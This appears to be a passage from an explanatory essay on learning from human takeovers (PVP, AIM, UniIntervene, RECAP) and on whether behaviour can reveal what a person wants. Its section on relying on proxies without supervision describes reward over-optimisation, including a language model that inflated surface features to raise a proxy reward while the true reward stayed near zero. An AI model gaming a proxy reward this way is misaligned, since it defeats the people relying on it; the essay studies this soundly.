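The same formula gives the effect of the crossing, with the pedestrian and the crossing swapped. Suppose *G* is 1.8 with both a pedestrian and a crossing, 0.4 with only a pedestrian, 1.2 with only a crossing and −1.6 with neither. The pedestrian's effect is then 1.3 and the crossing's is 2.1. This critic would still favour braking for a pedestrian away from a crossing, but the crossing would affect *G* more than the pedestrian would.

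The scenes should differ in nothing else, which is easy to arrange if the experimenters can choose the state in which each run starts. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses control over the starting state to find misleading inputs and hide them from a cloned policy, without asking the expert anything further. The paper reports tests on two simple control tasks. In a driving simulator, experimenters could put the car in the same place at the same speed and remove the pedestrian.

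If an agent fails to brake for a pedestrian away from a crossing, it may just be bad at detecting pedestrians. Training a control group of agents with pedestrians and crossings placed independently would settle this. If the control agents brake correctly, the input contains enough information, and the first agent failed because its training paired pedestrians with crossings. Training more groups with 1, 2 or 5 per cent of pedestrians away from crossings would show how much variety PVP needs.

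Training HG-DAgger, and PVP without TD learning, in the same scenes would show whether the value labels, or the way TD learning spreads them, reduce or worsen the confusion. Most of these runs could use a program as the supervisor, as in the PVP4Real simulations, so that the experimenters would know exactly what goal they had given it. A smaller number of runs with people could show whether the results hold for human takeovers.

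## Could any amount of behaviour settle what the person wants?

More varied training scenes would help an agent tell a pedestrian from a crossing. But even a record of what a supervisor would do in every state the car could reach would fit many different accounts of what the supervisor wants.

### Many rewards, one way of driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of 0 for everything is always one of them, because every policy then does equally well. To choose among the rest, they looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They also favoured rewards that are 0 in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These criteria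 are sensible, but nothing in the behaviour shows that they pick the right reward.

*Potential shaping* is a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. It assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state and adjusts the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a driver can go home by a quiet street or a busy one. Each route takes two steps, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 20 on the busy street and 0 everywhere else.

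| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to quiet street | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet street to home | 10 | 10 |
| Start to busy street | 0 | 18 |
| Busy street to home | 6 | −14 |
| Discounted total, quiet route | 9 | 9 |
| Discounted total, busy route | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The original reward describes someone who wants to get home and would rather avoid traffic. The shaped reward seems to describe someone who loves turning into the busy street and hates leaving it. Both people would take the quiet street, and they would prefer it by the same margin.

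If γ changes to 0.5, the two rewards rank the routes differently. The original reward gives 5 for the quiet route and 3 for the busy one, while the shaped reward gives 5 and 11. An agent that learned the shaped reward and planned with this γ would take the busy route.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, points out that adding the same constant to the reward at every step is harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If a drive ends on arrival, an extra point per step can reward the car for taking longer to get there.

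Random outcomes add another ambiguity. If one merge in ten causes a near miss, a penalty of 1 for each near miss averages 0.1 per merge, the same as a fixed penalty of 0.1 for every merge. On a road where half of all merges cause a near miss, the first penalty averages 0.5 per merge, while the second is still 0.1.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ by shaping, by a positive multiple, or by redistributing reward across possible next states without changing the expected reward. Many more rewards share the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

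### Wanting and planning

The discussion so far has assumed that the driver always chooses the best action. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It treats behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. An observer sees the behaviour but not the reward or the planner that produced it.

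Suppose a driver always brakes for cyclists. Three extreme accounts fit equally well:

| Account | Reward for braking | Reward for carrying on | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Brakes whatever the reward is |

The perverse driver wants to carry on but always does the opposite of what they want. No observation can refute this explanation, absurd as it is, because the perverse planner reverses the reward in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is short because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the given behaviour. They also assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so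 more data can't help.

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any account must reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The extreme accounts add almost nothing to that description. The rational one adds only "and the person wants whatever they do".
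3. A sensible account also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to include such details.
4. Any sensible account has a mirror image, with the reward and the planner both reversed, that is almost equally short.

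The third step is the weakest, because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with informal support and because program length depends on the programming language. The fourth step requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's wishes from their opposite.

Yet people often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

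They compare their result to David Hume's claim that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more broadly that behavioural data can't settle which choices people ought to make, which is a different question from what a driver wants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats values as psychological facts, and suggests using prior knowledge of people's beliefs and values to estimate which values best explain their behaviour. This would make the perverse driver very improbable, but only because the prior knowledge already treats such a driver as improbable.

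### The missing theory of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his "easy goal inference problem", a computer with unlimited processing power has a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must use it to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this version far from solved.

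Christiano thinks the difficulty is in modelling human error. Models are usually judged by how accurately they predict behaviour, but a perfectly accurate model of a driver would reproduce the driver's mistakes too. To do better than the driver, a machine must know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and it can't learn this from predictive accuracy. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people choose well apart from some random noise. Christiano doubts that describing human error well would be any easier than modelling human behaviour completely.

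He makes an exception for narrow tasks where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. His example is driving from one place to another, which is PVP's main test, and he contrasts it with designing a city or running a company. But for the exception to apply to PVP, people must also act roughly rationally when they take over, and the evidence on takeovers suggests that people correct a machine less well than they demonstrate a task.

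### The reward hidden in PVP's values

PVP never learns a reward, but its values imply one. Rearranging the Bellman update gives the reward that would have produced them:

$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The calculation below is not in the PVP paper. It uses the simplified values worked out earlier, with γ at 0.99.

| Action | Its value | γ × best next value | Implied reward |
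|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided action ten steps before a takeover | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Human action early in a long takeover | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.01 |
| Human action at the last step of the drive | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overridden action | −1 | unknown | undefined |

The TD loss leaves out the reward, so every step the car drives without a human takeover has an implied reward of 0, whether the car gave a cyclist plenty of room or hit one. In a real network the implied reward won't be exactly 0, but the difference is TD error that training hasn't removed and shouldn't be read as a preference.

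A human step in a long demonstration earns about 0.01, whether the person is braking for a child or cruising along an empty road. This number also depends on the training settings, so with γ at 0.9 the same driving would earn about 0.09 per step. The last step earns 0.50 only because nothing valuable follows it.

To get the reward for the overridden action, the formula uses the value of a state the car never reached. If the best value there could be anything from −1 to 1, the implied reward could be anything from −0.01 to −1.99. A reward of −0.01 would mean the action is almost harmless but leads somewhere bad, while −1.99 would mean it is terrible in itself but leads somewhere good.

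Taken literally, this reward describes a driver who wants only to do whatever people have done at the controls. It poorly describes someone who wants to get home without hurting anybody. The reward is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's "rational" account, which gives 1 point to whatever the person does.

More than one reward fits the same policy. Subtracting any number Φ(*s*) from all the action values in a state *s* leaves the best action unchanged but changes the reward those values imply. PVP's targets of +1 and −1 rule out most such changes in labelled states, but the designers chose those targets and use the same ones for every supervisor.

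*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if people don't choose in the way a reward-recovery method assumes, the method can still produce a well-defined reward, but it may not be the one people have. PVP's implied reward isn't even defined for half of its labels.

### What modest assumptions can recover

These results don't mean that behaviour tells us nothing. MILE's assumption that people choose better actions more often is a common one, known as *Boltzmann rationality*:

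$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

*Q*\* is the value of taking an action and then making the best choices afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With β at 1, the driver in the two-street example would take the quiet street about 97 per cent of the time. That figure would be 50 per cent under a reward of 0 and 3 per cent under the reversed reward. A long record of the driver's choices would therefore rule out both, and only rewards that rank all policies the same way as the true one would remain.

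More varied evidence can narrow the choice further. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that if people choose in this noisy way, their behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the original reward predicts that the driver will take the quiet street 88 per cent of the time, while the shaped reward predicts less than 1 per cent. Nobody can ask a driver to adopt another discount factor, so varying the roads is more practical.

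Other kinds of feedback can also constrain what the person might want. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) combines demonstrations with other feedback, such as comparisons, from several environments. It treats each piece of feedback as a noisy choice of the better option. A comparison between two near misses could reveal something that no takeover would. But interpreting the feedback still depends on a model of how people choose, and so does interpreting their answers when they are asked what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

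Sometimes an experiment can test the model itself. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail, while an observer sees only the picks. If an option succeeds half the time and the user mistakes a fifth of failures for successes, it seems to the user to succeed 60 per cent of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option really succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so the observer can never tell the two people apart.

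Biechy and colleagues show that an observer who can force a long run of failures can detect confirmation bias, in which people dismiss bad news about an option they already believe in. A biased user keeps choosing the option after an unbiased one would have given up on it. The same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. A PVP log gives an observer more information because it contains states as well as actions, but staging failures on a real road to study a driver would be dangerous.

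### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Every reply so far assumes something about how people choose, and the assumption will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A method that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds a reward with the right best policy as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But if the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the method tolerates only a wrong β.

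No standard model tolerated an error in the discount factor or in the description of how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate required an exact match at the time, and assumed that a small error in either would do little harm.

Skalse and Abate (2024) later showed that this was too optimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or environment can leave the learned reward at least 0.5 from the true one.

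In the two-street example, suppose Φ on the busy street is 400 instead of 20. The shaped reward still agrees with the original when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.89, it gives the busy route 9.34 and the quiet route 8.90, so the best route changes. Any smaller error in γ would also change the best route if Φ were large enough.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If a driver is almost indifferent between two actions, a tiny change in how often they choose each can reverse the apparent preference. The distance doesn't depend on how strong a preference is, so the reversal counts as a complete error even though little may be at stake.

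These are worst cases, and prior knowledge can exclude some of them. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if the true reward is known to be 0 except for a single transition. Skalse and Abate still advise caution in using IRL to find out what people want, and suggest checking the learned reward and combining behaviour with other data.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for slightly mistaken experts. If a reward close to the true one explains an expert's behaviour in every environment considered, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result, which allows any mistake that changes behaviour only slightly, whereas this one requires the reward that explains the behaviour to be close to the true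 one. A driver who slightly overvalues empty space might meet that condition, but a driver who reacts late might not, since there may be no nearby reward for which reacting late is the best choice.

People can also learn during the experiment, like a student who has never used a driving simulator's steering wheel. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer that watches someone improve. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, it can work out the best action in each state by assuming that it is the learner's most recent action there. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the learner's preferences. Recovering them becomes possible under a stronger assumption, that the learner is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates approach the true values.

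### Does the proxy need to identify wishes?

The observer in that study finds good actions using a reward that obviously misdescribes what anyone wants, since it gives all the credit to the last action taken. PVP can be defended in the same way, because its proxy values may produce good actions even if they don't describe what the person wants. Skalse and Abate distinguish using IRL to imitate someone, where the reward only has to produce good behaviour, from using it to find out what the person wants. Peng and colleagues' experiments mostly concern imitation, and nothing in this section casts doubt on their success rates. The arguments here do undermine their claim that proxy values "encode human intents", if that means someone could work out the intents from the values.

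Some questions about new situations can also be answered without identifying a unique reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee successful transfer even when the reward remains partly unknown. But people's beliefs are also unknown. A driver who slows down on a bridge may dislike speed or may think the bridge is icy, and only the driver who dislikes speed would still slow down in summer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which choices remain possible in a new situation when behaviour doesn't settle how an agent thinks the world works.

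PVP makes its own normative assumption that the person's action during a takeover is better than the one it replaced. In ordinary driving, this may be close enough to true to train a useful policy. But if a supervisor habitually cuts corners, the assumption doesn't let PVP distinguish a preference for cutting corners from poor steering.

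## What happens when the proxy is relied on without a person watching?

Once training ends, a PVP agent drives alone. Its weights no longer change, so it can't learn new bad behavior, but nobody is there to stop the bad behavior it has already learned. Researchers have also begun to use proxy value functions for part of the supervisor's job, either to decide when to call a person or to decide when to start an automatic recovery.

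### Why the policy finds overrated actions

A critic's scores always contain errors. Suppose ten steering angles are equally good and all deserve a score of 0.5, but the critic's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.65. With 100 angles, it will be about 0.75. Choosing the action with the highest score therefore tends to select the one whose score is most overestimated. An actor does much the same when it follows the slope of the critic's scores upwards.

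Takeovers counteract the critic's overestimates during training. If the actor tries a swerve that the critic rates too highly, the person takes over, and the critic gets −1 labels on similar actions.

The correction can be slow, though. Zhang and colleagues noticed that robots trained with human help often returned to bad states even after repeated corrections, which they attribute to overrated actions. Besides the choice of the highest score, they list three causes of overrating: the network only approximates the values, people's actions differ from the policy's, and a real robot collects data slowly relative to the number of training updates. Their method, GAINS, discards the most optimistic predictions when it computes training targets.

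Some mistakes are also too rare to appear in training. If a policy makes a certain mistake once in 100,000 steps, a training run of 40,000 steps has about a two-in-three chance of not including it. At ten steps a second, a car driving unsupervised would make that mistake about once every three hours.

The risk is greater if the agent keeps learning after the supervisor leaves. The old labels remain in the human buffer, but no new −1 labels are added. The actor may produce a swerve that the critic scores at 1.2. If the swerve leads back to a familiar stretch of road, TD learning may lower that score only to about 0.98.

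### How far can a proxy be optimised?

Most research on this problem concerns language models, which developers often train on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. In 2022, Leo Gao and co-authors measured what happens when training optimizes a model too heavily for such a reward. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so they could compare the proxy's scores with the gold scores it was meant to predict. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell.

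Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how this depends on the amount of human data. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove a limit on the improvement Δ in the true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons, and σ measures how much the true quality of possible answers varies. *p* is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given question. *K* is the *divergence budget*, which limits how far training may move the model's choices from where they started. For example, always choosing the answer that the proxy scores highest out of 100 uses about 3.6 units of this budget.

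Because the formula takes a minimum, a larger budget stops helping once *K* exceeds the logarithm. Beyond that point, the amount of data limits improvement, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit very slowly. If *p* is 1, the limit is 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ with a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results, although the "true" preferences came from a neural network.

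*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a language model was trained for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Training kept increasing the surface features until the answers reached the length limit.

The same mechanism applies to PVP, because choosing actions by an imperfect score favours actions whose scores are too high, whatever the scale. PVP's targets keep scores near 1 where there are labels, which removes the incentive to pursue ever larger scores. But the policy will still prefer an action whose score is only slightly higher. If a safe turn scores 0.98 and a dangerous one 0.99, the policy will move towards the dangerous one, and the size of the gap doesn't limit the harm that turn can do.

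Bounded scores may make the problem harder to notice. In *Better Call Reward*, anyone who tracked both rewards could see them diverge. But a PVP critic can score both good driving and an overrated mistake near 1, so its average score is little help in telling which one the policy has learned.

The formula itself doesn't apply to takeovers. Aouad and colleagues assume that the comparisons were chosen without knowing which answers would matter later, whereas takeovers happen where the current policy goes wrong, so a takeover may be more useful than a randomly chosen comparison. PVP also starts from an untrained network and has no divergence budget, though PVP4Real's cloning term similarly keeps the policy close to human actions.

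Takeovers resemble another remedy, repeatedly retraining the proxy on fresh human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis by Gao and co-authors indicating that this slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round. If the same is true of takeovers, they would delay over-optimisation without preventing it.

The published PVP results can't show what happens when the proxy is relied on without a person watching, because Peng and colleagues report the best saved version of each policy, which would hide any later decline. A direct test would be to stop collecting labels halfway through training, continue training without new ones, and have people count how often they would have intervened.

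### A proxy that decides when to ask

A machine that knew when it needed help would let its supervisor do something else in the meantime. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a proxy value function for this purpose. Their method is called AIM, and it reverses PVP's labels. The human action gets −1, and the policy's action gets +1 if it differs enough from the human's. A high score therefore means that a person would probably step in:

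$$J^{\text{AIM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q^I_\theta(s,a_h)+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f(a_r,a_h)\,(Q^I_\theta(s,a_r)-1)^2\big]$$

Here *a*ₕ is the human action, and *a*ᵣ is the action the current policy would take in the same state. The function *f* is 1 if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise. Cai and colleagues set ε to the average squared distance in the human buffer.

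PVP keeps the action that the person overrode, but AIM gets a new one from the current policy each time. Once the policy has learned to act like the person in a given state, its action there no longer gets a +1, and the agent becomes less likely to ask for help.

The method works as follows:

1. An expert supervises the first two drives in the usual way, which provides the first labels.
2. AIM scores the policy's current actions in the states where it drove alone, and sets a threshold that 5 per cent of those scores exceed.
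3. On later drives, the agent calls the expert whenever the score of its next action exceeds the threshold.
4. The expert drives until the policy's proposals are close enough to the expert's actions.

AIM adds the same TD loss as PVP, so that the agent can ask for help before it reaches the dangerous state. The TD loss uses the highest score in the next state, which belongs to the action the policy should choose in PVP but to the most dangerous action in AIM. Since a dangerous action is available on nearly every road, the loss as written makes all states look riskier than they are. This may do little harm, because the threshold depends only on how states compare with one another, and success fell from 0.82 to 0.57 when Cai and colleagues removed the TD loss.

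The score only determines when to ask the expert. A separate policy does the driving and learns by imitating the expert, as in HG-DAgger. The table shows results in MetaDrive, where each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's attention.

| Method | Who decides on takeovers | Steps driven by expert / total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 / 2,000 | 0.61 |
| PVP | Expert | 400 / 2,000 | 0.62 |
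| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 / 9,500 | 0.58 |
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 / 7,700 | 0.82 |

Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40 per cent in takeover cost and learning efficiency. That figure matches the relative difference in success in the driving task, where AIM's 0.82 is 41 per cent, or 24 percentage points, higher than ThriftyDAgger's 0.58. The two methods used almost the same amount of expert driving. AIM also did better in a grid world (0.63 against 0.42), with 400 expert steps compared with ThriftyDAgger's 2,000.

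The comparison with PVP depends on how one counts the expert's effort. PVP's expert watches every step, so the budget ran out after 2,000 steps of training, while AIM's expert counts as working only when called. AIM's policy therefore trained for nearly four times as long and learned from nearly five times as much expert driving. The comparison is fair if the expert's attention is the main thing to save, but it doesn't show that AIM learns more from each correction.

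AIM seems to request help in sensible places. On a straight test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, it requested help only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger kept requesting it along the whole stretch. When Cai and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the demonstrations each method had collected, AIM's demonstrations were about as useful as those PVP collected under constant supervision.

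The weak point is the assumption that a person would step in whenever the policy's action differs greatly from their own. Suppose the policy steers 0.3 to the left around an obstacle and the person would steer 0.3 to the right. The actions differ by 0.6, so the squared distance is 0.36, even if both routes are safe. Next to a cyclist, a difference of 0.1 could matter a great deal, but its square is only 0.01. AIM would be more likely to learn to ask for help at the obstacle than near the cyclist.

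The experiments can't test this assumption, because the expert was a trained program that followed the same distance rule when it supervised the first two drives. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to react to stalled progress instead. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test AIM with people and that they assume the expert always acts correctly.

A program also responds instantly, whereas a person who needs two seconds to look up and understand the scene would miss 20 steps at ten steps a second. In the PVP paper, Peng and colleagues had already warned about methods in which the machine asks for help, because someone riding in a self-driving car would be exposed to its unpredictable behaviour without full control.

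AIM's mistakes can also go undetected. If the proxy wrongly gives a dangerous state a low score, the agent doesn't call the expert, so nobody demonstrates the right action and the score isn't corrected. Also calling the expert at a few random moments would reveal some of these errors.

### A proxy that replaces the supervisor

*UniIntervene* describes a system that monitors a robot arm while it practises and itself takes over when the arm seems stuck. The system relies on a value function trained on progress labels, which rise from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt and stay at 0 for a failed one.

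The system estimates where the robot's current action will lead and how valuable the result will be. It then looks at the trend over the last eight steps:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i})$$

*V*ₜ is the estimated progress and Δ*V* is its change in one step. The risk *R* is positive if progress has been rising by less than 0.005 a step, with recent steps counting most. If *V* is 0.3 and hasn't changed for eight steps, *R* is about 0.02. If *V* has reached 0.3 by rising 0.02 a step, *R* is about −0.06.

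When the trigger fires, the system searches a memory of 120 to 240 recorded situations for the one most like the current one. Each recorded situation is paired with a later state from the same attempt that had a much higher value. A second policy, trained by cloning, then steers the arm towards that state. A person can still take over if this doesn't work.

The researchers added UniIntervene to HIL-SERL and tested it on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. People controlled 14.6 per cent of training steps, down from 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL alone, a reported reduction of 57 per cent. Average success rose by seven percentage points, from 81 to 88 per cent, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 8.6 per cent. With 20 test attempts per task, this is seven more successes in 100, which could be luck. The reduction in human control is much larger and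 more convincing.

### What becomes of intent when progress is the label?

UniIntervene learns its trigger from intervention points that a program marked in the recorded attempts, not from human takeovers. The program marked a point wherever the estimated value declined, levelled off or dropped sharply, so the supervisor's wishes affect the value function mainly through the decision about which attempts count as successes.

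Suppose the arm knocks over a cup 40 per cent of the way through an attempt and still inserts the module. The label at that moment is 0.4, and the next label is slightly higher. An additional loss penalises the value function whenever its estimate drops during a successful attempt. A person would probably have taken over when the cup fell, but the accident is labelled as progress. In a failed attempt, careful work gets a label of 0 even if it went wrong only at the end.

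Designers can avoid some of this with a stricter definition of success. In the eggplant-picking task, for example, an attempt counts only if the robot leaves the other objects undisturbed. But someone has to think of each requirement in advance, which is the difficulty with written rewards that PVP was meant to avoid.

A trigger based on progress could also treat an appropriate wait as a fault and push the machine to move, unless its training data included similar waits in successful attempts. A robot makes no progress while it waits for someone to move their hand, and neither does a car at a red light. In PVP, by contrast, a supervisor who approves of the wait doesn't intervene.

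People's behavior gives the trigger some support, but stalled progress explains only some of their takeovers. UniIntervene acknowledges that a poorly calibrated value function could trigger recovery too early or too late, and that people remain important for rare or unsafe failures.

UniIntervene is less exposed to over-optimisation than PVP because the robot's main policy learns from a task reward and doesn't maximise the progress score. But the recovery system chooses its targets by that score, so it could steer the arm towards a state that the value function scores too highly.

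### UniIntervene++

The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), no longer relies on a fixed value function. It trains a scheduler that hands control to one of three controllers: the learning policy, a program that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or CodePolicy, a program that plans the task from the objects' positions. The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus small penalties for using help and taking a long time.

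If the policy constantly received help, the scheduler might not detect its improvement. The system therefore reserves periods in which the policy must act without automated help. It lengthens these periods if the policy makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it.

| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
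| AutoSERL (recovers using one demonstration) | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene had a higher success rate than HIL-SERL in the earlier paper but only tied with it this time, although two of the five tasks were different. UniIntervene still needed much less human control. Its human-control figures on two of the shared tasks (15.8 and 10.9 per cent) are identical in both papers, so Lin and colleagues may have reused the earlier measurements.

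The robot received about as much help with UniIntervene++ as with HIL-SERL, but nearly all of it came from programs. Programs and people together controlled 56 per cent of the training steps with UniIntervene++, while people controlled 54 per cent with HIL-SERL. A person still had to be available to override the robot, and the 0.77 per cent excludes time spent watching because it counts only the steps a person controlled.

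Those programs now contain much of what the supervisor used to show the robot. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Without path correction, it was about 50 per cent. However, the scheduler relied less on help as training went on. In a ring-moving task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent and its success rate from zero to 88 per cent.

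### Corrections in large robot models

The American company Physical Intelligence uses both corrections and learned values to train π\*0.6, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the method, RECAP, in *π\*0.6*. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and a value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success.

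The computer uses these predictions to estimate whether an action helped. Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction, so the action has an advantage of +20. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the training example gets the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model learns to reproduce both kinds of action, each with its label. When the robot works, its instructions include the positive label.

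RECAP always gives human corrections the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues note that this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, which is close to the assumption behind PVP's +1. But RECAP doesn't automatically label the overridden action as bad. It uses the value function to label the robot's own actions based on how the attempt went, so the person's override has no direct effect on those labels.

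Amin and colleagues also caution that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections are unlikely to improve subtle aspects of performance such as speed. The team uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find by itself.

RECAP also trains its model on recorded actions instead of training an actor to maximize a critic's scores, so the model has less opportunity to find a strange action that the value function overrates. Some risk remains, because an optional setting exaggerates the difference between ordinary and "positive" actions. Amin and colleagues warn that turning it up too far can produce extreme, aggressive movements.

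On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. RECAP learns from the robot's own attempts as well as the corrections, so these results don't measure what the corrections alone contributed.

Here too, task progress has replaced takeovers as the main basis for the value function. People can still build a specific preference into the definition of success. In one folding task, an attempt counted as a success only if the shirt's collar faced up. Someone had to notice that the collar mattered and add it to the definition.

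### Could takeovers train software agents?

The systems described so far control vehicles, robots and characters in simple games. PVP's labels could in principle also train a language model that edits files or runs commands. If a person replaced a proposed command with a better one, the replacement would get +1 and the original −1.

A software agent can also show its command and wait for approval, as in Peng and colleagues' grid worlds, so the −1 would go to a command the person had actually rejected.

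Other parts would be harder to transfer. Two different commands can do the same thing, so a person's rewording doesn't necessarily mean the original was wrong. For tasks with a finite list of actions, AIM treats any difference from the human's choice as a reason to ask for help, so a software agent would ask about harmless differences in wording. Long tasks are also a problem for TD learning, because with γ at 0.99, a label 500 steps away contributes less than 1 per cent of its value.

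Language-model developers more often ask people to compare finished answers than to take control from the model. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimisation to get worse as agents work for longer without interruption. People could correct an agent by taking over while it works, but only at the steps they check.

### Tasks people can't demonstrate

PVP also needs a person who can do the task, or at least the part that goes wrong. Peng and colleagues contrast it with learning from comparisons, which also works for tasks people can't perform. Their example is a simulated six-legged robot whose controller sets the exact force at each joint. Hardly anyone could control it by hand, but most people can tell which of two clips shows better walking.

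If a person could stop such a robot but couldn't show it what to do instead, PVP would have −1 labels but no +1 labels. TD learning would have no positive values to spread, so the actions nobody objected to would settle near 0. The policy would learn to avoid certain movements without learning to walk. RLIF suits this situation better because it only needs to know when the person intervenes, but the person must also object when the robot stands still.

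Even when people can demonstrate a task, PVP does little to train the machine to do it better than they do. The human action gets +1, the highest label, so a faster or smoother movement can't score higher. RECAP's value function counts the steps until success, so it can favour actions that finish the task sooner than a person would. This is an advantage of progress labels, but they depend on someone being able to recognise success. A person may be unable to do so for a large change to a computer program if its faults will only appear months later.
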